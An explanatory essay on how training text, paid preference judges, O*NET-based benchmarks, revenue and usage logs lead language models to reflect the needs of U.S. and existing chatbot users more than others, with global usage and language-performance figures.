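# Whose needs should shape large language models: narrow samples and U.S.-centred design

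## What does it mean to build a language model around someone's needs?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. During training, software adjusts billions of numbers inside the program until its predictions fit a vast body of existing text. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions, and most people use it through a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. What it does well depends on developers' choices about text, feedback, tests and products, rather than on skills programmed one by one. Those choices favour some people's tasks over others'.

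### Where developers choose

Building a language model starts with training text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under European Union law, puts the text alone at more than 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and describes the mix as multilingual, with "strong English coverage". *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025), a paper on using language models in survey research, argues that internet text leans towards the outlook of English-speaking, educated and affluent people, so models imitate the views of rural people and minority language communities less accurately.

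Developers also deliberately add text to the training data. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI worked with experienced professionals to create examples of knowledge work, and it used other models to write material in languages and subjects where real text is scarce. OpenAI may also train on what people type into ChatGPT, unless they opt out, but people who never use ChatGPT add nothing to those conversations.

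The next step uses people's judgments. A worker sees two or more answers to the same request and picks the best one. The developer collects many such choices, known as preference data, and trains the model towards the kind of answer that people picked. Anthropic says in the system card (a long report of tests) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 that it engages workers for this through outside data-work platforms. A worker who likes thorough answers pushes the model in a different direction than one who reads slowly and wants two sentences would.

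Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks that developers use to score and compare models. In the same system card, the chapter on capabilities opens with seven entries on programming and command-line work, followed by physics, mathematics, office documents, legal work, healthcare and questions in many languages. The order proves little about priorities, but a team that uses scores to guide its work has no score for a task that no benchmark contains.

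Last, a developer decides what product to build around the model, what to charge and which customers to seek. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the two models as built for "the most daunting technical challenges" and lists them at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a page for software developers, recommends that model for "complex reasoning, coding, computer use, research, and document creation". OpenAI released it first to selected organisations, then to subscribers to its paid Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans. Small design choices matter too. *Attention to Non-Adopters* (Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues, 2025), a paper about Americans who rarely or never use chatbots, points out that wordy answers can put off people who speak English as a second language, and that some people struggle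 to type or to read on a screen.

### Need, want, use and opinion

Developers make all of these choices better when they know something about the people who will use the model. But several quite different things pass for knowledge of what people need.

Take a retired teacher who has to decide how to draw a pension and does not understand the options. A few evenings a week, they ask a chatbot for recipes. If a researcher asks what they would like from technology, they say "less paperwork". They also have firm views on taxes and how the government runs schools.

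Understanding the pension is a need because the teacher is worse off without it, perhaps by a good deal of money every month for life. Less paperwork is a want, something the person says they would like. The recipes are a use, what the person already does with the system. The views on taxes are opinions. The pension example is a real case, or close to one. An interviewee told Zhou and colleagues about failing to find anyone who works with people on pensions, and the researchers list pensions for retired teachers among the subjects a better benchmark could include.

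Suppose a developer has only the teacher's chat history. The developer would find recipes in it, and might conclude that retired teachers need help with cooking and set about improving the recipes. The pension is missing from the history because the teacher never asked about it. Perhaps it did not occur to them that a chatbot could help, or they would not trust one with money. Zhou and colleagues ran into this problem in pilot sessions with 15 people. Those who did not use chatbots found it very hard to imagine what they would use one for, and showing them typical uses risked teaching them that those were the correct ones. So the researchers stopped asking about chatbots and asked people for the greatest "pain points" in their daily lives.

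Chat histories are still some evidence of what people need. If thousands of people ask about pensions, thousands probably have a question about pensions. But people may also need help with things they don't ask about, and how often a task comes up doesn't show how important it is, since the teacher cooks every day and chooses a pension once. In their online survey, Zhou and colleagues asked separately how often a person met each kind of task, which three tasks were most important, which three caused the most pain, how much more help the person needed, and how likely they would be to use an AI tool that was good at the task. The same person can easily rank tasks differently across these five questions.

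What people say they want is a better but still incomplete clue to what they need. A request for "less paperwork" already suggests a remedy. A developer who took it literally might build a tool that fills in the pension forms in a minute, and the teacher would then submit the wrong choice sooner. The British government's guidance for people who design public services, *Learning about users and their needs*, recommends describing the user's problem without specifying the solution. In its example, a person needs a reminder, and the designer works out whether to send an email or a letter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* adds that people often want things they do not need, and sometimes do not want something they need because they have not seen that it matters. Researchers still should not ignore what people say, because whatever account they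 substitute for the teacher's own may be wrong.

Developers also can't tell from a need alone what the person will use. The interviewee with the pension problem wished for a consultation with "someone who understood where we're at", which sounds like a wish for a human adviser. This person needed help with a pension, but not necessarily from a chatbot, and even a model that explained pensions perfectly might not change their habits.

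Opinions are the furthest removed from needs, but the two are easy to confuse because survey researchers have good tools for measuring opinions. The claim in *Recalibrating the Compass* about rural people and minority language communities is about how well a model can imitate their answers to survey questions. That is worth knowing, but a model could match the average retired teacher's views on taxes and get the pension rules wrong, or explain the rules well while sounding nothing like a retired teacher. Opinions do have some connection to needs, since they may affect which advice a person will accept. Still, finding that a model's opinions resemble those of Americans does not show that it meets Americans' needs.

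### Samples, and the people they miss

Evidence can also be about the right thing but come from the wrong people. The target population is everyone a study's conclusion is meant to cover. The Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines, a University of Michigan reference work, define it as the population about which a survey's sponsor wants to draw inferences. The sample is the people the researchers study. A pollster can learn a great deal about a country of millions from a sample of a thousand, provided that everyone in the country had a known chance of selection.

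A coverage gap occurs when part of the target population has no chance of being selected for the sample. Researchers usually draw their sample from a list, such as a telephone directory or a company's customers, and miss anyone who is not on it. Lohr warns in the handbook chapter *Coverage and Sampling* that such omissions can make estimates misleading. Drawing a larger sample from the same list reduces random error but does not close the gap. Even a very large sample from a list of chatbot users, for example, will exclude people who do not use chatbots.

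*Coverage Error in Internet Surveys* (Pew Research Center, 2015) found that the harm done by a gap in a survey's coverage depends on the question. Pew, a polling organisation, surveyed a panel in the United States whose members mostly answered online. Those who could not or would not, about 18% of the panel after weighting, usually answered by post. They were poorer and older than the online group, with 56% aged 65 or over, against 24%. Pew calculated the results of 406 survey questions for the full panel and again for the online group alone. Political preferences hardly changed. Only nine results differed by 5 percentage points or more, and all nine concerned the internet or digital technology. For example, the estimate of adults who used the internet daily was 82% from the online group alone and 69% from the full panel. Among people aged 65 and over, the figures were 74% and 39%.

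So an online survey would have described retired teachers' politics fairly well but been badly wrong about their use of technology. Pew Research Center had already applied the usual correction, weighting the online group to match the demographic profile of all American adults, and the error remained. Older people who answer surveys online can represent those who don't on questions about voting, but much less well on questions about internet use.

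Pew Research Center attributed the small differences on the 397 questions partly to the small size of the group left out. This is another reason not to take too much comfort from them, because a sample of chatbot users would have left out a much larger group, at least until recently. Zhou and colleagues cite a June 2025 survey in which 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT. A developer who learned about Americans' needs from ChatGPT conversations at that time would have had no evidence from most of them.

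Psychology has a similar problem on a global scale. In *The Weirdest People in the World?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) coined the label WEIRD for societies that are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. They drew on a count of participants in studies in leading psychology journals between 2003 and 2007. Americans made up 68% of them, and 96% came from Western industrialised countries, which hold about 12% of the world's population. Many were undergraduates on psychology courses. Henrich and colleagues object that researchers wrote about "people" in general without checking whether others were alike, and that where comparisons did exist, the usual participants were often the outliers. They do not argue that results from such participants are false, or that human beings have little in common.

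Zhou and colleagues compare the neglect of people who do not use chatbots with psychology's reliance on participants from WEIRD societies. The comparison is fair, but the two gaps are separate. Chat logs leave out a retired teacher in Ohio who has never opened a chatbot, even though the teacher lives in a WEIRD society. They do include a programmer in Nairobi, outside such a society, who uses a chatbot all day. Interviewing the teacher in Ohio would not show what a retired teacher in Nairobi needs, because their pensions work under different rules.

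### A question of fact and a question of value

Whether developers build language models around the right people's needs is both a factual and a moral question. The factual part is whose needs shape models now. Training records, the make-up of the workforce that judges answers, the contents of benchmarks and tests of how well models serve different groups all help answer it. The moral part is whose needs should shape models, which facts such as the number of annotators cannot settle.

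People arguing about whose needs should shape a model easily confuse moral questions with factual ones. Suppose a developer discovers that nearly all its evidence about needs comes from Americans. A critic calls this unfair, which is a moral judgment. An engineer replies that people elsewhere need much the same things, which is a factual claim that research could test. An executive says that a company owes most to its paying customers, which is another moral claim. If the engineer is right, much of the practical complaint no longer applies, even for someone who thinks the executive is wrong.

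Zhou and colleagues objected that developers keep learning about the same group of people, because they study chat logs and preference data, which come mostly from people who already use chatbots. They therefore interviewed 23 people with little or no experience of chatbots and surveyed 230 people online, 136 of whom rarely or never used one. Their own sample was also narrow, since every participant was in the United States, the interviews were in English, and nobody could take part without internet access and a computer or phone.

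The researchers acknowledged this, writing that they "do not advocate for a solely U.S.-centric approach" to identifying needs and choosing tasks. They cautioned that their findings might not hold in other parts of the world or even for other Americans, and said they hoped to prompt similar work with different populations. The caution is clear, but developers cannot tell from it which findings would hold in another country, or whose needs should come first when there is no time or money to study everyone's.

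## How does evidence about one group's needs come to shape a model?

Zhou and colleagues had to seek out people who do not use chatbots. Developers get most of their evidence more easily, from conversations on their own servers, workers they pay to judge answers, ready-made lists of tasks, and sales. Each of these sources leaves out some people, though not always the same ones.

### Conversation logs

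A developer can learn what people do with a chatbot by sampling conversations and having software sort them by subject. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) does this for ChatGPT messages sent between July 2024 and September 2026. According to OpenAI's notes, software removed personal details and classifiers then labelled the messages, which researchers did not read. The sample comes only from accounts that individuals manage themselves. OpenAI warns that it probably understates business and technical use because it omits company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. For an earlier release, OpenAI also removed deleted conversations and messages from anyone who had opted out of training or gave their age as under 18.

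OpenAI's sample excludes people who never use ChatGPT and includes very little from light users. OpenAI gives every message roughly the same chance of selection, so someone who sends 200 messages in a month counts 200 times as much as someone who sends one. Anthropic (2026), in its January report on how people use Claude, also samples conversations rather than people, but it notes that in earlier work, accounting for which users the conversations came from made little difference to the results.

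Claude's users are an unusual group. In April 2026 Anthropic began surveying a random sample of them, and in June it reported on about 9,700 people whose answers it could link to their sessions (Anthropic, 2026). About 30% had jobs in computing or mathematics, which make up 4% of U.S. employment, and only 12% were women. Few were drivers, cooks or builders. The survey represents Claude's users imperfectly, because some people ignore surveys and Anthropic dropped anyone with fewer than five sessions, but the share of computing workers was close to computing's share of Claude use. ChatGPT has a broader group of users. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted it by July 2025, and that the early excess of male users had shrunk dramatically.

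Logs can also overstate how well a model works. Anthropic points out in the January report that users choose which tasks to bring to Claude. If they avoid tasks they expect to go badly, the success rate in the logs will be higher than it would be across everything people might have asked. A developer could see good results on questions about money and decide that nothing needed fixing, unaware that the retired teacher with the difficult pension had phoned a relative instead of asking the model.

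### Paid judges

Preference data could correct some of this, because a developer can pay anyone to compare two answers, including people who have never used a chatbot. But researchers who need such judgments often recruit on sites like Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for money. In September 2025, Zhou and colleagues recruited 500 people in the United States through Prolific's standard sampling, with no extra filters, and asked about their chatbot use. Fewer than 5% had never used one. The researchers compared this with the 66% of Americans who had never used ChatGPT.

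The Prolific survey measured how often people used AI chatbots in general, listing Gemini, Claude and Co-Pilot as well as ChatGPT, while the 66% figure covers only ChatGPT. Someone who used Gemini every day but had never tried ChatGPT would count as a user in the first survey but not in the second, so the true gap is smaller than it looks. It is still very unlikely to be small. For Prolific's workers to match the country, about 60% of Americans would have to have used another chatbot but never ChatGPT, the most popular one.

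The gap's effect on a model is less clear. Zhou and colleagues checked Prolific's workers in general, who may differ from the people who judge answers for OpenAI or Anthropic. The researchers did not test whether people who use chatbots prefer different answers from people who don't, but inferred it from other studies, which found that annotators' backgrounds affect how they label text. That seems a reasonable guess, since someone who reads chatbot answers all day has probably learned to skim and may not mind a long one.

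*Why AI Is WEIRD and Should Not Be This Way* (Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 count of Mechanical Turk workers that found 75% in the United States and 16% in India. The count predates today's chatbots, so it is more useful as history than as a description of who judges their answers now.

Even a perfectly representative panel of judges would have limited influence, because judges choose between answers to requests that somebody has already written. If nobody has written a request about teachers' pensions, judges can't reward a good answer to one.

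### Lists of tasks

People choosing tasks for a benchmark of work usually start from the Occupational Information Network (O\*NET), the U.S. Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. The edition used in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) has 923 occupations, broken down into 18,796 short task descriptions, such as preparing adjusting journal entries for an accountant. O\*NET also scores how important most of these tasks are to the job, by averaging survey respondents' ratings on a five-point scale (*Who Delegates to AI?*, 2026).

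AI companies classify conversations from all over the world under O\*NET headings, which American officials wrote to describe American jobs. For its January report, Anthropic sampled a million conversations from one week in November 2025 and matched them to O\*NET tasks. The most common task, at 6%, was modifying software to correct errors. OpenAI publishes ChatGPT messages under O\*NET's work activities, and *Working with AI* (2025) did the same for conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot.

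Sorting requests by O\*NET's catalogue of jobs often does no harm, since a software error is much the same anywhere. It can mislead when a request isn't part of anyone's job. In Anthropic's data for November 2025, educational instruction and library work, the category for teachers and librarians, was the second largest on Claude.ai, with 15% of conversations. But most of those conversations were help with coursework or preparing teaching materials, so a pupil's question about algebra could count as teaching. Likewise, a request from a woman who looks after her father at home would have to be listed under a paid carer's job or left unclassified. Anthropic reports what is in the category and also groups requests by their content, without the catalogue, but someone who saw only the O\*NET totals couldn't tell which requests came from people doing those jobs.

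It matters more when a developer uses the catalogue to choose what to test. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe how OpenAI built a benchmark of economically valuable work:

1. They took the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of U.S. gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what the country produces.
2. Within each sector they looked for the five occupations that earned the most in total wages and were mainly digital. An occupation counted as digital if at least 60% of its O\*NET tasks were, with more weight on tasks that O\*NET rates as relevant, important and frequent. OpenAI's GPT-4o model did the labelling.
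3. They recruited professionals from the resulting 44 occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, to write tasks based on their real work. The full set has 1,320 tasks.

An occupation's total wages are its number of workers multiplied by their average pay, so a job can get onto the list by being common, well paid or both. Unpaid work scores zero however many people do it. Farming is a main livelihood in many poorer countries, but it makes up only about 1% of U.S. GDP and could not be selected. Patwardhan and colleagues say they left out manual work and tasks that involve communication between people. The retired teacher's pension could appear only as part of someone's job, such as a financial adviser's.

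None of this is a fault in GDPval as a measure of how AI might affect the U.S. economy, but it becomes one if developers treat the score as a measure of how useful a model is to people in general. Extending the benchmark doesn't necessarily help. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks and brings the number of occupations to 80, but the added occupations also come from O\*NET.

Most benchmarks do not follow the U.S. economy even this closely. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared American jobs with 43 benchmarks for AI agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps, for example by using a web browser). The benchmarks contained 72,342 tasks in total. The researchers sampled tasks from the larger benchmarks and had a language model match each task to O\*NET. Human annotators checked 90 of the matches and agreed with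 about nine in ten. The tasks clustered in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of American workers. Management accounted for 1.4% of the matched examples and legal work for 0.3%, although 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. Tasks that involve dealing with other people were also rare, though most jobs include some. GDPval had the widest coverage of the 43.

Benchmarks therefore reflect what programmers do, along with a few other kinds of office work, rather than what Americans as a whole need or even do at work. Wang and colleagues attribute this mostly to convenience. It is easy to write clear instructions for a programming task and to check automatically whether the program runs, but much harder to do either for managing a team.

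### Who pays

Money also influences what developers work on. Economists argue that an inventor pays to develop an invention once and then earns from everyone who buys it, so a problem that troubles rich buyers attracts more effort than an equally bad problem among poor ones. The resulting inventions suit the places where those buyers live and may work badly elsewhere. Economists call this inappropriate technology, an idea that CGIAR, a network of agricultural research centres, describes as 50 years old.

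In *Inappropriate Technology*, Moscona and Sastry (2025) measured how well farming technology developed for one place suits another. Pests and diseases vary by place, so a seed that resists one country's pests may be little use elsewhere. Biotechnology companies have done a lot of research on fighting the corn rootworm, which attacks maize in the northern hemisphere, but the large companies have neglected the maize stalk borer, which attacks the same crop in sub-Saharan Africa.

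This pair is typical. In slides on the study, Moscona (2023) gives an average of 57.2 patents worldwide for each pest or disease present in the United States and 11.1 for each one that is not. The contrast is sharper among pests found in only one country, with 42.1 patents each for the United States, 1.9 for India and 1.0 for Brazil. India has far more farmers than the United States, so if patents followed the number of people affected, India's pests would have more of them. Moscona and Sastry also found that new plant varieties spread less to countries whose pests differ from those of the leading innovators, and that those countries produce less as a result. Using an economic model, they estimate that the mismatch explains 15–20% of the differences between countries in farm productivity.

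AI developers have a similar incentive, since customers in rich countries can pay more per month or per token. But the farm study doesn't show how strongly this incentive affects them, and there are two reasons to be cautious about the comparison. First, a gene that protects maize from rootworm does nothing against the stalk borer, whereas a model that gets better at reading contracts may well get better at reading pension rules too. Second, the pattern Wang and colleagues found isn't what a pure search for revenue would produce, since benchmarks largely ignore management, which is among the most valuable kinds of work in the economy. However, university researchers, who have no customers to please, built many of those benchmarks. Companies' private tests might track revenue more closely.

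### Does the process feed itself?

Together, these channels could form a loop. Developers study the people who already use chatbots, then train and test models on those people's tasks, so the models get better at them. People with other tasks get little help and give up, or never try a chatbot at all. The next round of logs and judgments then comes from the same kind of people as the last. Zhou and colleagues describe a similar cycle, which they introduce with "we speculate".

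Some of the loop is well documented. Logs cover only people who use the models, and the Prolific check shows that at least one large pool of paid workers also consists almost entirely of users. Developers say they train on conversations and paid judgments, but they do not say how much difference this makes, so outsiders cannot tell whether a wave of recipe requests changes the next model. The idea that models then improve more for the people studied is largely conjecture. Testing it would mean tracking a model's performance on neglected tasks over several years, and most of those tasks have no benchmark.

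Better data exist on whether people take up a model that suits them. In its January report, Anthropic found that U.S. states with a 1% higher share of computing and mathematical workers had 0.36% higher Claude use per person. That share alone accounted for nearly two-thirds of the variation between states. The pattern extended beyond programmers. The more a state's mix of jobs resembled the mix of tasks in Claude conversations, the more its people used Claude. The loop would produce this result, but people who sit at a computer all day also have more occasion to use a chatbot. That could explain the result too, and a correlation isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

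The users have also been changing, whereas a strong loop should keep them much the same. Between August and November 2025, use of Claude became more even across U.S. states. Anthropic estimates that use per person could be equal across states in two to five years, though it is extrapolating from three months. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that new sign-ups had brought in more casual users, and that personal use had risen from 35% to 42% of conversations on Claude.ai. By June it had found that the newest users brought tasks from lower-paid work. But the January report found no sign that low-use countries were catching up, or that high-use countries were pulling further ahead.

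I would be reading these figures too generously if I treated every new user as equal. A different mechanism may matter here.

 

The Decoder, a technology news site, highlighted a finding in the March data that people get better results from Claude the longer they have used it. If experience causes the improvement, latecomers would start at a disadvantage even if developers gave everyone's needs the same weight. But early users may have been better at using such tools to begin with.

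### Do models improve at tasks nobody chose?

A model developer might reply that the choice of tasks matters much less than all this suggests, because developers train a model on an enormous range of text and what it learns from one task carries over to others. A model that can read a long document, follow its rules and explain them in plain words can do so for a teachers' pension scheme as well as for a software licence, even if nobody chose pensions as a goal. On this view, language models differ from pest-resistant maize because they also benefit people whom developers never studied.

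How people use chatbots at work offers some support for this. David Deming, one of the researchers behind *How People Use ChatGPT*, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that white-collar professionals in different industries use ChatGPT for similar tasks. Even among educators, the top use was documenting and recording information rather than teaching. In a July 2026 report, OpenAI classified work messages from a sample of U.S. users and found that 61.5% concerned generic tasks, such as writing emails or scheduling meetings, while 21.8% concerned tasks specific to the user's occupation. If most requests draw on the same few abilities, improving those abilities helps many people at once. This evidence is limited, however, because it comes from people who already find chatbots useful.

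Zhou and colleagues accept that models trained on current users' data may turn out to be good at other things. But they object that when a model handles a task by luck, nobody has designed for that task, tested the model on it or fixed what goes wrong. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a failure can go unnoticed. A poetry benchmark may not contain a single haiku, so a model could score well on it and still be unable to write one. A good score on "financial questions" could also hide a weakness on pensions.

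Tests across languages measure more directly how far ability carries over. *XLGoBench* (2026) tests models on the same logic puzzles in different languages, so any difference in the scores must come from the language. Leading models still do worse in some languages than in others, but only on very long reasoning problems. Ability therefore carries over well enough for shorter puzzles, but the remaining gap would have stayed hidden without a deliberate and expensive search. Running the test cost about $2,100 for one model and $6,900 for another.

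The argument from general ability is most convincing for skills such as reading, calculating and explaining. It is weaker where a good answer depends on local facts that are scarce in the training text, such as the rules of a small pension fund, or on whether the reader wants two sentences or twelve. But a model may handle such cases well even if no one has tested it on them. To find out, a developer could ask a few dozen retired teachers for their real pension questions and have someone who knows the rules mark the model's answers.

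## Are language models really centred on people in the United States?

People who call language models U.S.-centred may mean that most users are American, that researchers mostly study Americans, that the models work best in English, or that they answer opinion questions as an American would. Most users live outside the United States, but academic research on people and computers has drawn heavily on Western participants, and often on Americans alone. Models still work better in English, though the gap has narrowed for some widely spoken languages, and many people who write English have never been to the United States. On opinion questions, researchers keep finding that models' answers lean towards the views of Western countries in general, but the method they use is too unreliable to show much about any particular model.

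### Who uses chatbots

A developer who relied on American chat logs would learn mostly about younger Americans. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026, and *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 49% use them. The share in 2024 was 33%, though Pew worded the question differently then and asked only people who had heard at least a little about chatbots. *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026) breaks down use by age for ChatGPT alone. In the 2026 survey, 61% of adults under 30 used it, as did 55% of those aged 30 to 49, 37% of those aged 50 to 64 and 19% of those aged 65 and over. The oldest group's share has nearly doubled in a year, but about four in five of them still do not use ChatGPT.

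For the rest of the world, the widest comparison comes from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period, using telemetry (usage data that its own products send back) rather than a survey. It then adjusts for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices and operating systems. Microsoft presumably collects more data in a country full of Windows computers than in one where most people go online by phone, so the estimates depend a good deal on those adjustments. Our World in Data also notes in *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

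Microsoft estimates that 31.3% of working-age Americans used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, which put the United States 21st in the world. Pew's figure for the same months was 49%, but it measures something different, because Pew asked adults of any age whether they ever use a chatbot. Leaving out people over 64, who use chatbots least, should have raised Microsoft's figure, so either Microsoft misses many users or many of the people Pew counted go months without opening a chatbot. The exact rank means little, because Denmark, Germany and Poland were all within 0.3 percentage points of the United States. It is much safer to say that Americans are not the heaviest users, since the figure was 47.8% in France, 63.4% in Singapore and 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates.

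The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports Microsoft's newer estimates, for the second quarter, in *UAE Leads the World in Generative AI Use at 73.3%* (2026), an article in Arabic. Use rose to 33% in the United States and to 18.8% worldwide. Microsoft also compares the Global North with the Global South. The Thai news site RYT9 explains in *Microsoft Reports Continued Growth in Generative AI Use* (2026) that the North means wealthy industrialised countries, including Japan, South Korea and Israel.

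| Share of working-age people using generative AI | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Gap in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| North's rate divided by South's | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap as widening, which is true in percentage points, but the ratio has barely changed. Throughout the period, people in the Global North were a little under twice as likely to use AI as people in the Global South.

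More than two-thirds of AI users live in the Global South, even though the rate of use is lower there, because the South has far more people. For rates of 28.8% in the North and 16.2% in the South to average out at 18.8%, about a fifth of the world's working-age people must live in the North. Out of every 1,000 working-age people, then, roughly 206 live in the North, of whom 59 use AI, and 794 live in the South, of whom 129 use it. Americans are about 4% of the world's working-age population and around 7% of users. If Pew's 49% is the better figure for the United States, and Microsoft is right about everyone else, the American share of users rises to about 11%.

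Some of the inequality in use comes from internet access. In the Global North, 90.1% of people are online, compared with 65.7% in the South. Dividing use in the first quarter of 2026 by access gives a rate of about 31% among people online in the North and 23% in the South, which lowers the ratio from 1.8 to 1.3. This estimate is rough because the access figures cover all ages and come from an earlier year. Still, it suggests that a good part of the gap has little to do with how well models suit people in poorer countries, and that making models good at different tasks would not close that part.

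India is now ChatGPT's largest market by weekly users, according to Prabhjeet Singh, OpenAI's managing director for India, in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT's Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026). Singh said in November that the country's audience had doubled since January but gave no total. In February, OpenAI had put India at more than 100 million weekly users, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, still ranked the country second to the United States, according to Yang's Chinese-language report *OpenAI: India Overtakes the US as ChatGPT's Largest Consumer Market* (2026). If India had close to 100 million weekly users in January, it had around 200 million by November. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, put the worldwide total at just under a billion in July.

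Having the most users does not give Indians the most influence over ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced a plan in India for less than $5 a month, as Yang reports, and then offered a free year of it to people who signed up from November 2025. Singh credited the growth to people finding "relevance and deep use cases", but the free year must have helped. Singh also said it was difficult to turn users into paying subscribers. Indians should already have a great deal of influence if developers rely on chat logs, but if developers prioritise revenue, as seed companies did with maize pests, a hundred million Indians on free plans may have less influence than a much smaller number of American businesses.

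### Whom researchers study

Computing researchers have examined whether their own field shares psychology's reliance on WEIRD participants. In *How WEIRD Is CHI?*, Linxen and colleagues (2021) recorded the countries of participants in papers from 2016 to 2020 at CHI, the leading conference on how people use computers. Western samples accounted for 73% of the findings, though samples from elsewhere became slightly more common towards the end of the period.

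The share was even higher at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, where many researchers publish work on whom AI treats badly. In *WEIRD FAccTs*, Septiandri and colleagues (2023) examined 128 papers from 2018 to 2022 that studied people and made clear where they lived. All participants came from Western countries in 84% of the papers, and from the United States in 63%.

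Septiandri and colleagues then applied a similar test to ICWSM, a conference on social media research, in *WEIRD ICWSM* (2024). Of 420 papers, 37% used only Western data. The share is probably lower because people post on social media from almost everywhere, and researchers can collect the posts without recruiting anyone.

The CHI figure is a share of findings and the other two are shares of papers, so the difference between 73% and 84% means little. But the gap between 37% and either of them is too large to dismiss.

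Where researchers live explains part of the pattern. At FAccT, the variety came from researchers who interviewed or surveyed people locally. A researcher in Brazil adds a country to the record by interviewing Brazilians, but not by downloading a ready-made American dataset. But when most of a field's researchers work in the United States and Europe, local interviews will mostly be with people there. Zhou and colleagues' entirely American sample also fits this pattern.

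These audits are good evidence about research published up to 2022, the year OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but weaker evidence about how companies design language models today. Companies seldom publish what they learn from interviewing customers, and OpenAI has good reason to talk to Indians because it is building a business in India. Much of the research at these conferences also has nothing to do with finding out what people need. The audits do support the narrower complaint that a developer in Nairobi or Jakarta who can't afford a large study and relies on published research will mostly read about people in the West.

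### Which languages work well

Being centred on English is different from being centred on the United States. A model that works best in English suits a lawyer in Lagos or a student in Dublin as well as someone in Ohio, but it does not suit an American who is comfortable only in Vietnamese. Speaking the language that models handle best also does not guarantee that people will use them more, since working-age people in France are considerably more likely than Americans to use generative AI.

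Developers often measure the language gap with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in English covering dozens of school and professional subjects, and with MMMLU, the same exam translated into 14 languages. Microsoft reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, answered about 50% of the MMLU questions correctly in Japanese and 70% in English. GPT-4o, a year later, reached about 80% in Japanese and 89% in English. GPT-5 showed no such gap on a harder version of the exam, scoring 87% in Japanese and 85% in English.

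An exam translated into Japanese doesn't necessarily test knowledge of Japan. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) found in *Global MMLU* that 28% of MMLU's questions require culturally specific knowledge, and that 84.9% of the questions requiring geographic knowledge concern North America or Europe. A model could therefore do very well on a Japanese translation by knowing about American institutions. Microsoft, however, cites better evidence from research on licensing exams for Japanese doctors and other health professionals, on which accuracy rose from about 51% in earlier models to more than 90%. Japanese examiners write those exams for people who will work in Japanese hospitals, so the results do show some command of local knowledge. The rise in accuracy is harder to interpret because the studies covered more than one exam.

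Microsoft also argues that better performance in Asian languages has brought in new users. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI grew by 43% in South Korea, 36% in Thailand and 34% in Japan. Use in South Korea surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was substantially better at Korean than earlier models. If Microsoft is right, this is the opposite of the loop in which people don't use AI because it neglects their needs, and their needs continue to be neglected because they don't use it.

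The timing fits, but Microsoft has not tested the explanation. It also mentions other possible causes, such as widespread smartphones, enthusiasm for AI and, in Japan, national policies. Its chart for Japan also marks the release of a popular image generator, which people can enjoy whatever language they speak. Another difficulty is that the 14 languages of the translated exam include the main language of only three of the fifteen countries where Microsoft found use grew fastest, South Korea, Japan and El Salvador. Use rose by a quarter or more in Laos, Mongolia and Kyrgyzstan, but the exam can't show whether models got better at Lao, Mongolian or Kyrgyz. Models may have improved in those languages as well, or use may have been growing quickly in many places for reasons that had little to do with language.

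Even the languages in the exam are an odd selection for learning about poorer countries. Swahili and Yoruba are the only ones that originated south of the Sahara, and Hindi and Bengali are the only Indian ones. An average over 14 languages can also rise because of Spanish and German while Yoruba lags behind. The logic puzzles described earlier don't help much, because a model can solve them without knowing anything about a place.

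Developers have a commercial reason to improve their models in languages with many speakers. Yang reports that Prabhjeet Singh said most of India does not mainly use English, and that OpenAI's focus there is on Hindi and regional languages, voice features and products for cheap Android phones. With a few hundred million possible customers, the work can pay for itself. A company has little commercial reason to spend money on a language with 200,000 speakers, most of them poor, and benchmarks are also least likely to exist for such languages.

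### Whose opinions models resemble

Researchers find out which opinions a model expresses by giving it a survey. For a question with four possible answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", they can measure the probability the model gives to each answer as its next words, then compare it with the share of real people who chose that answer. If a group splits almost evenly and the model puts 95% on "strongly agree", the two distributions are very different, even if "strongly agree" was also the group's most common answer.

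Santurkar and colleagues used this method in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), with questions from Pew's surveys of American adults. They compared models' answers with those of the whole American public and of 60 groups within it. No model came close to matching the American public as a whole, and the gap was about as large as the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Models trained on human judgments leaned towards the views of liberal, educated and well-off people, and matched the views of people over 65 poorly.

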